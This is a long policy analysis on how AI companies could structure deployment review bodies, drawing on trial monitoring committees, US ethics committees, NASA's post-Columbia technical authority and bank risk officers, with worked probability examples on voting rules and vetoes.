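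The case for keeping interim results secret is itself stronger. If a sponsor knows them, any change it makes to the trial will raise suspicion, even if the reasons are good. Doctors who hear that one treatment is ahead may stop enrolling patients. Early results are also often wrong, as they were in a trial run by the maker of the obesity drug Contrave.

The company, Orexigen, ran a trial called LIGHT to check whether Contrave raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. After a quarter of the planned number of these events had occurred, the interim result was good enough for the FDA to approve the drug in 2014 while the trial continued. Orexigen was supposed to keep the result confidential, but in March 2015 it disclosed the result in a securities filing about a patent. Patients on Contrave had had 35 events, compared with 59 among patients on placebo, an apparent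 41% reduction in risk.

Most of the advantage soon disappeared. Steven Nissen, who led the trial, and his colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016 that by the halfway point there had been 90 events among patients on Contrave and 102 among those on placebo. Between the two looks, patients on Contrave had 55 events and patients on placebo had 43. The early gap was about 2.5 standard errors, but an O'Brien–Fleming boundary with four looks would have required about 4 at that stage. After the disclosure, the academic leaders recommended ending the trial and Orexigen agreed, so LIGHT did not establish whether the drug was good or bad for the heart.

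The monitoring committee could not have prevented Orexigen from disclosing the figures. They came from a real analysis, and Orexigen had them legitimately because it needed them for its application. A firewall inside a company works only if the company is willing to maintain it, and Orexigen's patent and share price gave it reasons to disclose.

### A board that could go to someone else

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced interim results showing that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a large US trial. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen more recent data suggesting 69% to 74%, thought the announcement misleading. It wrote that night to the company and to US government bodies supporting the trial, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

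The institute published the board's concern within hours, saying that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information and so given an incomplete view of the vaccine's effectiveness. Three days after its first announcement, AstraZeneca reported a figure of 76% from a fuller analysis.

The board had no power to correct a press release, but it could send its letter to a second recipient that did not depend on AstraZeneca and was free to publish, so its members did not have to break confidentiality by going to a newspaper. In Pfizer's case the equivalent was the FDA, which never had to intervene. Advice is much harder to ignore if the adviser can send it to an outsider with the authority to act on it.

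The final figure was only three points below the first, and the public dispute may have made some people distrust a vaccine that worked well. An outside recipient therefore needs to be able to judge when a private correction would be enough.

### How often do sponsors apply pressure?

There is little direct evidence on how these committees stay independent of the sponsor. For the DAMOCLES study, researchers interviewed experienced committee members and studied four committees that had faced difficult decisions. Members said that clear terms of reference mattered most when a decision was hard, and they wanted time at the start of a trial to agree on them. For a related survey, *Data monitoring in randomized controlled trials* (2005), Clemens, Elbourne and colleagues sent questionnaires about committee practice to a sample of 45 authors who had published trials.

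These methods can find open disputes, but they could easily miss quieter pressure. Sponsors choose committee members, so a member who clashes with one sponsor may get fewer invitations from others and never become one of the "experienced members" whom researchers interview. Research that relies on published trials' authors also leaves out trials that were never published. The rarity of open disagreement is reassuring only if committees also recommend stopping trials when they should, which none of this research measured.

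### What carries over to AI companies

A monitoring committee oversees a trial that is already under way, while a deployment review body mostly decides whether a deployment should begin. The closest equivalent in an AI company is therefore deciding whether staff or customers should keep using a model as incidents accumulate, which a body that reviews only launches does not do.

An AI company could adopt the charter, the quorum rule and the conflict rules almost unchanged. It could also give the statistician's job to an analyst outside management who has no part in the launch and no bonus that depends on it. The analyst would compile the test results and answer the members' questions. The company could not keep all the results secret from its developers, because they run many of the tests themselves. But an outside tester could withhold some test questions from the developers so that they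 could not train the model to pass them.

Statistical boundaries are much harder to transfer because AI companies have no equivalent of the randomised comparison. When 82 patients die in the group taking a drug and 51 die in the comparison group, the second figure shows how many deaths to expect without the drug. If a hospital suffers a cyberattack after a model's release, nobody can count how many attacks would have happened without the model. Rare harms also need very large samples. If testers see no dangerous behaviour in 1,000 randomly chosen sessions, they can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about three sessions in 1,000. For a model with millions of users, that could still mean thousands of incidents.

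A company can still set danger thresholds in advance, which reduces argument later, but it cannot calculate how often they will be wrong. It should also limit its freedom to change them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would make that decision knowing how its own model had scored, whereas trial sponsors who change their plans in response to outside news are supposed to do so without knowing their interim results.

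Patients in a drug trial have normally agreed to take part, and doctors examine them and record what happens, whereas victims of an AI-assisted fraud or cyberattack have not consented and may not know that a model was involved. A review body that wants to monitor harm after release therefore needs reports from security firms, hospitals and others outside the company.

Drug companies and AI companies differ most in what happens when management ignores the committee's advice. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell its product, so ignoring a warning can cost it the whole investment. American law does not require an AI company to get a comparable licence before releasing a model. If an AI company set up a committee with the same advisory role but no regulator behind it, its executives could reject a recommendation with few consequences, and outsiders might never hear of it.

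A company could create a partial substitute by promising, in its published safety framework, to notify a named outside body within a few days whenever management rejects a recommendation to stop or delay. The notice would include both the review body's reasons and management's. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that broke this promise could face penalties. The outside body would need permission to publish at least a summary, without dangerous technical details, because otherwise management would face no further consequence for ignoring the warning.

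## How do research ethics committees resist sponsors and their own institutions?

A research ethics committee, which US law calls an institutional review board, can prevent a study from starting, whereas a monitoring committee can only advise the sponsor. Researchers generally need an ethics committee's approval before they begin a study on people that a federal agency funds, or one that tests a drug or device regulated by the FDA. Some committees belong to the university or hospital that wants to do the research, and others belong to companies that charge for reviews. In both cases a refusal can cost the committee's parent organisation money, as it would at an AI company.

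Congress introduced the requirement in 1974, after the press revealed that US health officials had left Black men in the Tuskegee study untreated for syphilis. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tells this history in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

### Two yes votes can be enough

The committees work under two sets of rules. The Common Rule, which about 20 federal departments and agencies follow, covers research that they conduct or fund. It is part 46 of title 45 on eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The FDA has its own rules for trials of the products it regulates, in part 56 of title 21 (eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* (1981)). Both sets contain these requirements:

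- A committee has at least five members with varying backgrounds.
- At least one member's main concerns are scientific, and at least one member's are not.
- At least one member has no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who is affiliated with it.
- A majority of the members must be present at the meeting, including a non-scientist.
- A study needs the approval of a majority of the members present.
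- A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review, except to give information that the committee requests.

The committee can also invite outside specialists, but they have no vote.

The non-scientist has to attend meetings, but the unaffiliated member does not, as GAO points out. A hospital committee can therefore approve a study at a meeting where everyone works for the hospital. The rules also don't prohibit one person from filling both seats.

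Low attendance also makes approval easier. In a committee of five, three members are a quorum, so a majority of two can approve a study. If each member independently judges correctly 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, a majority vote approves 10.4% of unsafe studies when three members attend and 5.8% when all five do.

Abstentions make approval harder, because a study needs a majority of the members present rather than of the votes cast. If seven members attend and the vote is three to two in favour with two abstentions, the study fails. In a deployment review body with the same rule, a member who abstained because they felt unable to judge a model would in effect be voting no.

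The committee must explain a refusal to the researcher in writing and allow a reply. Its minutes must record how many members voted for, voted against and abstained, and the reasons for any refusal or required change. They need not give reasons for an approval without changes, but they must summarise any disputed issues. An AI company should ask for reasons for approvals too, since investigators will want to reconstruct those decisions after an accident.

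### An override that works in one direction

Officials of the institution may turn down a study that the committee has approved, perhaps because it would cost too much, but under section 46.112 of the Common Rule they "may not approve the research" if no committee has approved it. Section 56.112 of the FDA's rules is identical. A university president who thinks the committee is being far too cautious has to persuade its members or change the study until they accept it.

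Suppose that a committee of seven, deciding by simple majority, approves 3.3% of unsafe studies and 96.7% of safe ones. Officials, who are keener on research, would approve half of the unsafe studies and 99% of the safe ones. If officials could overturn both approvals and rejections, half of the unsafe studies and 99% of the safe ones would go ahead. If they could overturn only approvals (a one-way override), a study would need approval from both groups. Assuming the two groups' errors are independent, 1.7% of unsafe studies and 95.7% of safe ones would then go ahead.

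The one-way override therefore gives a lot of protection while adding few refusals. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the chief executive reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the group's accuracy limits unsafe approvals only if the chief executive follows that advice.

Officials still have indirect ways to get a study approved. The membership rules set no term of office and no grounds for removal, so an institution could replace a difficult member and resubmit the study. Officials can also understaff the committee, although the Common Rule requires "sufficient" staff. As worded, section 46.112 requires approval by "an IRB", which need not be the committee that first rejected the study.

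### Members with ties to the sponsor

Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 893 ethics committee members at 100 US academic institutions about their industry ties, and about two thirds replied. The results, published in 2006, showed that 36% of respondents had some relationship with industry in the previous year, such as paid consulting. Many of these ties never created a conflict, because the member's committee didn't review a study by the company or a competitor. But about a third of the members who did face such a conflict said they had voted on the study at least once.

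The team repeated the survey in 2014. Among members with conflicts, the share who did not always disclose them had fallen from 45% to 20%, according to GAO. Even so, 32% did not always leave the room while colleagues considered the study, and 25% had voted on it. Both surveys asked members to report their own breaches, so the true figures may be higher.

Committee chairs reported less voting by conflicted members than the members themselves did. Harvard Gazette (2009) described a survey in which every chair who had dealt with a conflict in the past year said that no conflicted member had ever voted. The chairs answered a few years after the first group of members, and practice may have changed in between. But a quarter of conflicted members still admitted to voting in 2014, so some chairs probably did not know that conflicted members were voting in their meetings.

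Committee members often decide for themselves whether to withdraw from a review because of a conflict of interest. *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) reports two-hour interviews with 46 committee chairs, administrators and members. Interviewees described members who wanted to help a colleague's study or hold back a rival's, and conflicts in which the money would go to a member's colleagues or institution rather than to the member. A register of payments from drug companies would not reveal these conflicts.

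A single conflicted vote can triple the share of unsafe studies a committee approves. Suppose one of seven members approves everything, the other six judge correctly 80% of the time, and approval takes four votes. The committee then approves 9.9% of unsafe studies, compared with 3.3% when all seven members are honest. If the conflicted member leaves, a majority of the remaining six is still four, and the committee approves only 1.7% of unsafe studies. But it also refuses 9.9% of safe ones, compared with 3.3% for seven honest members. This example gives an upper bound on the effect of a conflicted vote, since a member who once consulted for a company will not approve everything it submits.

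An AI company would struggle to apply the recusal rule as written. If owning shares in the company is a conflicting interest, all seven employees on the review body would have to recuse themselves, and the body would lose its quorum. The company would have to reserve recusal for special stakes, such as having built the model or receiving a bonus tied to its launch, and find another remedy for the interest all employees have in common.

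University committees face a similar problem because their members' employer earns money from research. In GAO's sample, four of the five committees attached to institutions bar people responsible for winning research funding from membership. Under that policy, the product manager in the seven-member body would answer questions and leave before the vote.

### Committees that charge for their reviews

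GAO calls a committee "independent" if it does not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. In 2021, independent committees made up only 2% of US committees but reviewed 48% of the drug research in FDA data, up from 25% in 2012. The pandemic may have inflated the 48% figure by halting much research at universities and hospitals.

Some of these committees are non-profit, but private equity firms own the two largest, WCG and Advarra. Those two committees reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent committees in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that campaigns for tighter rules, says two companies still review nearly all the US drug trials sent to for-profit committees.

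A commercial committee's customers are the companies whose studies it reviews. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that a focus on profit or speed could make committees with private equity owners less attentive to risks to participants. Three said that for-profit committees might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client.

The committees have set up barriers between their reviewers and their sales staff. Practices that GAO collected include barring members from owning shares in the company, keeping sales staff out of meetings, and preventing investors from seeing which studies the committee is reviewing. Some companies also restrict members' access to the business's financial information. Federal rules require none of these practices. They cover the conflicts of interest of individual members but not those of the organisation that runs the committee.

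These barriers can keep a member from knowing what a refusal would cost. They do less to limit the influence of the managers, who know which clients are unhappy and decide how many studies each meeting must cover. An AI company could still use the idea by leaving launch dates and revenue forecasts out of the documents it gives reviewers.

In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported, in an article carried by Swissinfo, that WCG and Advarra also sell drugmakers a wide range of other trial services. The article said this blurs the line between the reviewer and the reviewed. According to a summary of the investigation in GTMR's *Private equity* (2025), the drugmaker Novo Nordisk repeatedly chose WCG to oversee its trials although Novo's corporate parent owned part of WCG. If WCG ever approved a study it should have refused, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it had made an honest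 mistake or done Novo a favour, though the shared ownership is not evidence that it approved such a study.

### A fake device goes to three committees

The best direct test of how commercial committees judge a dangerous study is small and old. In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device for women recovering from surgery, a company to make it and a researcher with a forged medical licence. They designed the device to resemble FDA examples of significant-risk products and left parts of the study plan vague. They sent the plan to three independent committees, which they chose for their light initial paperwork. Kutz (2009) presented the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

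One committee asked for small changes, mainly a consent form in simpler language, and then approved the study unanimously. In its minutes, it described the device as "probably very safe". It relied on the investigators' false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown that this was false. The committee also did not ask for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

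The second committee did ask for those results. The third requested a diagram of the surgical cuts. Both asked so many questions that the investigators, who had no medical expertise, gave up. A member of the third committee later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the committee had voted unanimously to reject it. None of the three committees questioned the forged licence.

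Both reported votes were unanimous, so a different majority requirement would not have changed either result. The three committees worked under the same federal rules on membership and voting but differed in whether anyone checked the applicant's statements. A deployment review body that accepts a product team's assurance that a safeguard works is in the same position as the first committee, however many votes it requires.

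ProPublica identified the first committee as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said it had trusted its members' professional credentials. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and soon announced that it would close.

The same investigators also advertised a committee that did not exist, promising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a request to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. At least one sponsor was evidently willing to send its study to a committee it knew almost nothing about.

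Three committees are far too few to estimate how often commercial reviewers approve dangerous studies, and the test did not include university committees. GAO later listed fictitious studies among the possible ways to measure how well committees work. An AI company could test its own review body by occasionally submitting a report on an invented model with a hidden danger. It would need many such tests, because even if the body caught the danger in all ten of ten tests, the company could be 95% confident only that the body misses fewer than about one in four.

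### Choosing a lenient committee

A sponsor that can choose its review committee can try another if the first refuses. If each committee approves 3.3% of unsafe studies and errs independently, a sponsor that tries three has a 9.7% chance of getting an unsafe study approved, and one that tries ten has a 28.8% chance. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each committee about earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it had seen too little evidence that repeat applications were a problem.

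A disclosure rule would miss a sponsor that goes to the most lenient committee first. Suppose one committee approves 20% of unsafe studies and two others each approve 1%. A sponsor that knows their reputations goes straight to the first, so it has no earlier refusal to disclose. The two strict committees then protect nobody, and they lose business. GAO's investigators found Coast in much this way, by searching online for committees with undemanding paperwork.

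Similar things can happen at AI companies. For example, executives might send a model to a different internal panel, or hire a testing firm known for mild reports. They might also claim that a model needs no review, as someone allegedly did with GPT-4 Turbo. A company can prevent some of this by assigning all models above a set capability level to one review body, and by giving that body a record of every outside test the company has commissioned, including abandoned ones.

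### The case for commercial committees

One serious argument for commercial committees is their experience. A hospital's committee may see a certain kind of complex trial once a year, while a commercial one may review hundreds. IFP, a US think tank, argues that this makes commercial reviews faster and more consistent, and may make them safer for participants. Some of GAO's interviewees also credited private equity money for the committees' well-trained staff. Speed matters because delay can keep a useful treatment from patients.

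A committee with many clients also depends less on each one. A university committee that refuses a famous professor's study must keep working with the professor and the dean, whereas a commercial committee may never hear from a disappointed sponsor again. This argument is weaker for the largest clients, and weaker still if the committee's parent company also sells them other services. Reputation matters too, because big drug companies want their data to survive an FDA inspection, and Coast went out of business within months of its exposure.

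IFP would also let academic researchers choose among accredited committees, to press slow ones to improve. Its proposal depends on whether accreditation can detect a lenient committee. In the United States, one organisation accredits the programmes that protect research participants, and it had already accredited all the major independent committees when GAO reported. Some experts told GAO that the process focuses on policies and paperwork and does not audit meetings or decisions. Competition will mainly reward speed if sponsors can easily observe it but nobody can observe quality.

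Nobody has shown that commercial committees make worse decisions than university ones. GAO found no validated measure of how well any committee protects participants. The two responsible federal agencies later gathered experts to discuss possible measures but adopted none, according to GAO's updates through December 2025. Critics of commercial committees therefore rely on the committees' incentives and a few incidents, while supporters mostly cite how quickly and professionally they work.

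### Taking the choice away from the sponsor

In the United Kingdom, sponsors pay no fee for ethics review of research in the National Health Service, so a committee does not lose income by refusing a study. Public bodies, including the Health Research Authority in England, run the committees, and the members are volunteers. An applicant who is refused can appeal, and the service, not the sponsor, arranges for a different committee to review the study. Members can still make mistakes, and a government that wants to attract drug trials may press for quicker answers.

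American rules contain a partial equivalent. When several US institutions take part in a federally funded study, a single committee normally reviews it for all of them. Either the funding agency names that committee, or the lead institution proposes one for the agency's approval. A company that pays for its own drug trial does not need this approval.

Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld have proposed non-profit committees that are independent of research institutions and use commercial working methods, Penn Medicine reported. These committees would have no shareholders, but they would still need customers if sponsors chose and paid them, so the proposal also needs a way of assigning studies to committees.

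For AI, an industry association or a government institute could keep a list of qualified outside reviewers and assign one to each major release, with every company paying into a common fund. One company can't set this up alone, but it could approximate it by hiring an outside reviewer for a fixed term of several years, paying a fee that doesn't depend on the reviewer's findings, and giving up the right to dismiss the reviewer early over a decision.

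### What a charter can copy and what needs a law

An AI company could adopt much of the ethics committees' procedure now. The table separates the parts it can adopt on its own from those that require a law.

| Feature of US ethics committees | What an AI company's charter can do | What law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Required members, quorum and majority | Copy them, and also require an outside member to attend | The company cannot waive them before a difficult vote |
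| Recusal | Exclude members with a special stake in the launch | Inspectors can compare the minutes with members' declared interests |
| Recorded votes and written reasons | Copy them, and extend reasons to approvals | Inspectors can read and copy the records |
| One-way override | Copy it, until the company amends the charter | Officials cannot change the rule |
| No start without approval | Promise it | Skipping the review can make the results worthless |
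| Penalties for a careless committee | Replace members or end a reviewer's contract | A regulator can stop the committee's work |

The one-way override would be very easy for a company to write down, but the directors who adopt it can usually repeal it. To make repeal harder, the charter could require the review body's consent to any amendment, or a six-month delay before a change takes effect. The company could also put the override in its published safety framework, which SB 53 makes enforceable. It could still change the framework, but would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

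Universities and drug companies obey their ethics committees largely because of the consequences of disobeying. Under the FDA rules in the eCFR, the agency may disregard data from a trial that no proper committee approved, which can make the trial worthless to the company. The FDA can also stop a failing committee from approving new studies, bar new participants from ongoing studies, and disqualify the committee or its parent institution. An AI company's charter cannot create a comparable loss for the company.

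Legal powers have little effect without inspectors. The FDA carried out an average of 133 committee inspections a year from 2010 to 2021. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to visit all 2,300 or so US committees once. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections, the other responsible agency, aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. In a review it completed in 2024, the FDA found that independent committees handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the committees it had selected for inspection. GAO reports that the FDA now plans to inspect each independent committee at least every five years. A law on AI deployment review would need a similar schedule, weighted toward the bodies that clear the most capable models.

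An AI company should not copy the committees' test for approving a study. Committee members weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge, but under the rules they should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This keeps a committee from blocking a study because its findings might influence public policy. The same restriction would defeat the purpose of a deployment review body, which exists mainly to prevent harm to outsiders.

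## Should a safety team be able to block a release alone?

An ethics committee can stop a study, but only as a group and after a vote. A safety team with a veto could stop a release even if every other member of the review body wanted to proceed. The main argument for this power is the risk that commercial interests will capture the body. When members are honest, a veto causes many needless refusals and prevents few unsafe approvals, but in a captured body it may be the only remaining way to stop an unsafe release. Anthropic's 2025 two-signature rule came close to creating such a veto on paper.

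### Four kinds of veto

A charter can make a veto more or less final:

- An absolute veto stands until the holder withdraws it, so the company has to improve the model, the safeguards or the evidence.
- A delaying veto stops the release for a fixed time, such as 30 days, after which the body can vote again.
- A board-reversible veto stands unless the board of directors overturns it.
- A veto reversible with published reasons lets the chief executive go ahead after publishing the objection and an answer to it.

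A delaying veto does little against a captured majority, which will vote yes again when the delay ends. The delay helps if someone else can use the time, for example if testers confirm the danger or directors step in. Since a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal, a company can let more people delay a release than refuse it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could trigger. The proposal concerns a project run by the US government, but a company could adopt the same rule.

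Publishing reasons works only if someone who matters to the company reads them. The safety team should write its own summary, because a chief executive who wants to release the model has an incentive to make the objection sound weak.

### One honest member among captured colleagues

Suppose a simple majority decides and four of the seven members are captured, so they always vote to approve. The body then approves every model. If one of the three honest members gets a veto and is right 80% of the time, that member in effect decides every case, so 20% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones get through. If a second honest member also has a veto, both must approve, which happens for 4% of unsafe models (0.2²) and 64% of safe ones (0.8²). Giving all three a veto lowers these rates to 0.8% and 51.2%, the same as requiring all seven members to agree.

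| Rule | No captured members: unsafe / safe approved | Four captured members: unsafe / safe approved | Five captured members: unsafe / safe approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7, no veto | 3.3% / 96.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 of 7, one veto | 2.0% / 78.6% | 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% |
| 4 of 7, two vetoes | 1.1% / 63.6% | 4% / 64% | 4% / 64% |
| 6 of 7, no veto | 0.04% / 57.7% | 10.4% / 89.6% | 36% / 96% |

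When every member is honest, giving one member a veto raises the share of safe models refused from 3.3% to 21.4%, while the share of unsafe models approved falls only from 3.3% to 2.0%. Even with four captured members, a six-vote rule refuses fewer safe models and approves fewer unsafe ones than a single veto does, because any two of the three honest members can block a release, so one member's mistake isn't enough to block it. The veto becomes more valuable as more members are captured. If six are captured, the body approves every model under the six-vote rule, while an honest veto holder still stops four in five unsafe models.

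A company can improve on a single veto holder by giving one veto to a panel. If three honest safety staff decide by majority vote, 10.4% of unsafe models and 89.6% of safe ones get through, however many of the review body's other members are captured. These figures assume independent errors. In the earlier example of shared evidence, the tests miss the danger in one unsafe model in ten, and each reader is then as likely to approve that model as a safe one. Two separate vetoes would then let through 10% of unsafe models overall (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²), compared with 4% if errors were independent.

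Letting the board reverse a veto can do more harm than good. Suppose the body is captured, and the board overturns 90% of the single holder's mistaken vetoes but also 25% of the correct ones. The share of safe models approved rises from 80% to 98%, but the share of unsafe models approved rises from 20% to 40%. If 90% of the models reviewed are safe and an unsafe approval is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, appeals reduce total losses only if the board overturns fewer than about 2% of correct vetoes. If an unsafe approval is only nine times as bad, the limit rises to about 22%. A charter could therefore allow ordinary appeals for moderate risks and require a large majority of directors to overturn a veto for the gravest ones.

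### Why advice may not be enough

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, drew criticism for treating decisions to proceed and decisions to halt the same way. Leadership made both and the board could reverse either, so the framework had no veto points. One suggested remedy would require the testing team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board all to approve a risky deployment, and give each an emergency stop. If each judged correctly 80% of the time and erred independently, requiring all four approvals would let through only 0.16% of unsafe models but also only 41% of safe ones. The proposal allowed for this by expecting people to disagree without always using their veto.

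There are good reasons to treat blocking a release differently from approving one. A company can lift a block a week later, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Commercial pressure also mostly favors release, and a veto can only stop one. If the company gains control of the veto holder, the worst outcome is usually that a release goes ahead as it could have without a veto.

A veto also gives its holder a reason to examine the evidence closely. Under a five-vote rule, one member's no rarely changes the outcome, but a veto holder can block the release alone and so cannot later blame the majority for approving it.

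Supporters of vetoes often cite the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. A veto could have prevented the launch only if the engineers, rather than their managers, had held it.

### What NASA did after Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank struck the wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The shuttle programme controlled schedule, cost, safety and exemptions from technical requirements. Safety staff depended on the programme for funding and were largely silent in the meetings about the damage.

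Columbia therefore suggests that a veto is not enough. The safety staff who might have held one raised no objection, and the worried engineers lacked evidence. Managers had refused their request for images of the shuttle in orbit, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without them. An AI safety team in the same position would need the power to order tests as well as to block a release.

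A year before the Columbia accident, a task force had suggested giving NASA, its contractor and an independent safety function one of "three keys" each to every launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this imperfect but agreed that an independent function should be able to stop launch preparations. It recommended a technical authority that would set standards, grant all exemptions from them, verify that a shuttle was ready and decide what counted as an anomaly, so that programme managers could no longer dismiss a problem by reclassifying it as routine maintenance. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

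The investigators based the recommendation partly on organisations with better records. The US Navy's reactor programme, which separates technical authority from programme management, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Air Force rockets, which the Aerospace Corporation independently verifies, failed in 2.9% of launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. But the investigators chose these organisations because they had succeeded, and the Air Force and commercial rockets may have differed in other ways.

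NASA built something weaker than the board recommended. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) recounts that NASA first planned a system of independent "warrant holders" with authority over technical matters, then moved away from it. NASA instead set up separate chains of authority for programme management, engineering, and safety. The engineering and safety chains have their own funding and reporting lines. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* nevertheless describe this system as implementing the board's recommendation.

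Under NASA's rules for space flight programmes, a dispute between a programme and a technical authority moves up both chains of command until someone resolves it, with a final appeal to the agency's head, the Administrator. The programme can sometimes proceed at risk in the meantime, if the next level up is told. Individual employees can also file a formal dissent, which must reach at least two levels of management above the original decision and can be appealed as far as the Administrator. The technical authority helps the dissenter through the process, and NASA forbids retaliation.

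NASA's engineers have a guaranteed hearing and something close to a veto that a board can overturn. The final decision belongs to an official who is also responsible for the agency's budget and schedule. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was 68% even without the reform.

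### Who would get the job, and who could take it away?

A chief executive who knows that the head of safety can block a launch will choose that person more carefully, and may prefer someone agreeable. The company might be safer with an adviser who finds problems and has to persuade management than with a veto holder who misses them. Suppose an adviser recognises 80% of unsafe models and management follows half of the warnings, which stops 40% of unsafe models. An agreeable veto holder who recognises only 30% can stop at most 30%.

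A veto stops more unsafe models than advice does only if the veto holder's detection rate is higher than the adviser's detection rate multiplied by the share of warnings that management follows. If management follows only a quarter of the warnings, the adviser stops 20% of unsafe models, and even the agreeable veto holder stops more. This objection is therefore strongest at companies that already listen to their safety staff, which are also the companies where a veto makes the least difference.

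The obvious remedy is to let someone other than the chief executive appoint the veto holder. NASA does this only in part, because a programme manager must agree to the choice of the engineer who will hold technical authority over the programme. The Navy's reactor programme instead relies on a long term for its director, who serves for at least eight years. An AI company could let a board committee choose the veto holder for a fixed term and require the committee's consent before anyone dismisses them.

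Management can also weaken a veto by leaving its holder in place but withholding staff. Before the Columbia accident, shuttle programmes "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programmes they oversaw. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. Separate funding helps, but somebody has to keep defending it. Fifteen years after the accident, NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) still called for a plan to address the risk of underfunding the agency's health and medical authority.

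The wording of a veto matters when the post that carries it is vacant. If a release goes ahead unless the holder objects, management can dismiss the holder and launch before appointing a successor. If a release needs the holder's signature, a vacancy blocks it, which gives management a reason to fill the post quickly. The charter should also name a deputy in advance so that a long illness doesn't stop every launch.

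### Does a powerful risk officer make a bank safer?

Some statistical evidence comes from banks, many of which have a chief risk officer who is supposed to restrain profitable but dangerous business. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US banking groups. They built an index of risk controls from six facts, including whether the bank had a risk officer, whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how often the board's risk committee met. They measured risk by the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, which was 4.7% across the sample.

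Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis had lower tail risk (smaller losses on their worst days) during it. In 2007 and 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in an index of risk-function strength was associated with 10.64% lower tail risk. Over 1995 to 2010, the same rise was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. That would reduce the average worst-day loss from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful but modest improvement.

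Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether strong risk officers caused the lower tail risk, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a higher rank. They ran several further tests to rule this out, and the results suggest that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. Their index measures the risk officer's standing and board oversight, not the power to block a trade. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the risk officer's relative pay alone had no significant link to tail risk.

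The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, made a better test possible by requiring large banks to create a board risk committee and the largest to appoint a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich found no evidence in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* that either requirement changed how much risk the banks took. They ran 120 statistical tests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Risk fell significantly in 3% of the tests, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the rest. JPMorgan Chase already had both a risk officer and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012).

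The two sets of results are compatible. Banks that chose to give risk officers high standing were somewhat safer, while banks that were required to create the post were no safer. The banks under a requirement may have appointed agreeable people or given them little influence, although neither study shows this. An AI company that creates a safety veto only to satisfy a regulator could well end up no safer either.

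### A veto that nobody uses

If a safety team hasn't used its veto for years, using it can seem openly hostile, and colleagues may assume that the team never will. NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The investigators found that this was not true in practice, and that managers sometimes disregarded safety time-outs.

An unused veto may also be working well, because product teams fix problems before the holder has to object. To tell the two cases apart, a company could record every concern the holder raised and what changed as a result. Requiring a signed decision on every release would make using the power routine, but a signature means little unless it is based on independent analysis. For example, NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness before Columbia's last flight.

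Other members may review releases less carefully because they expect the veto holder to catch everything. If one member of an honest body gets a veto and the other six stop reading the reports and always vote yes, unsafe approvals rise from 3.3% to 20%. Collecting everyone's written opinion before the veto holder speaks would make this easier to spot. As another safeguard, the Navy's reactor programme requires management itself to examine a decision critically when nobody offers a minority opinion.

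### When several people can say no

Once the safety team has a veto, the security chief and the lawyers may ask for one too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why giving out more vetoes is dangerous even if everyone means well. If any member of a group can take an action alone, and each estimates its value with some random error, the most optimistic estimate determines whether it happens. The group therefore acts too often, which they call the unilateralist's curse. If any member can block the action instead, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the group acts too rarely.

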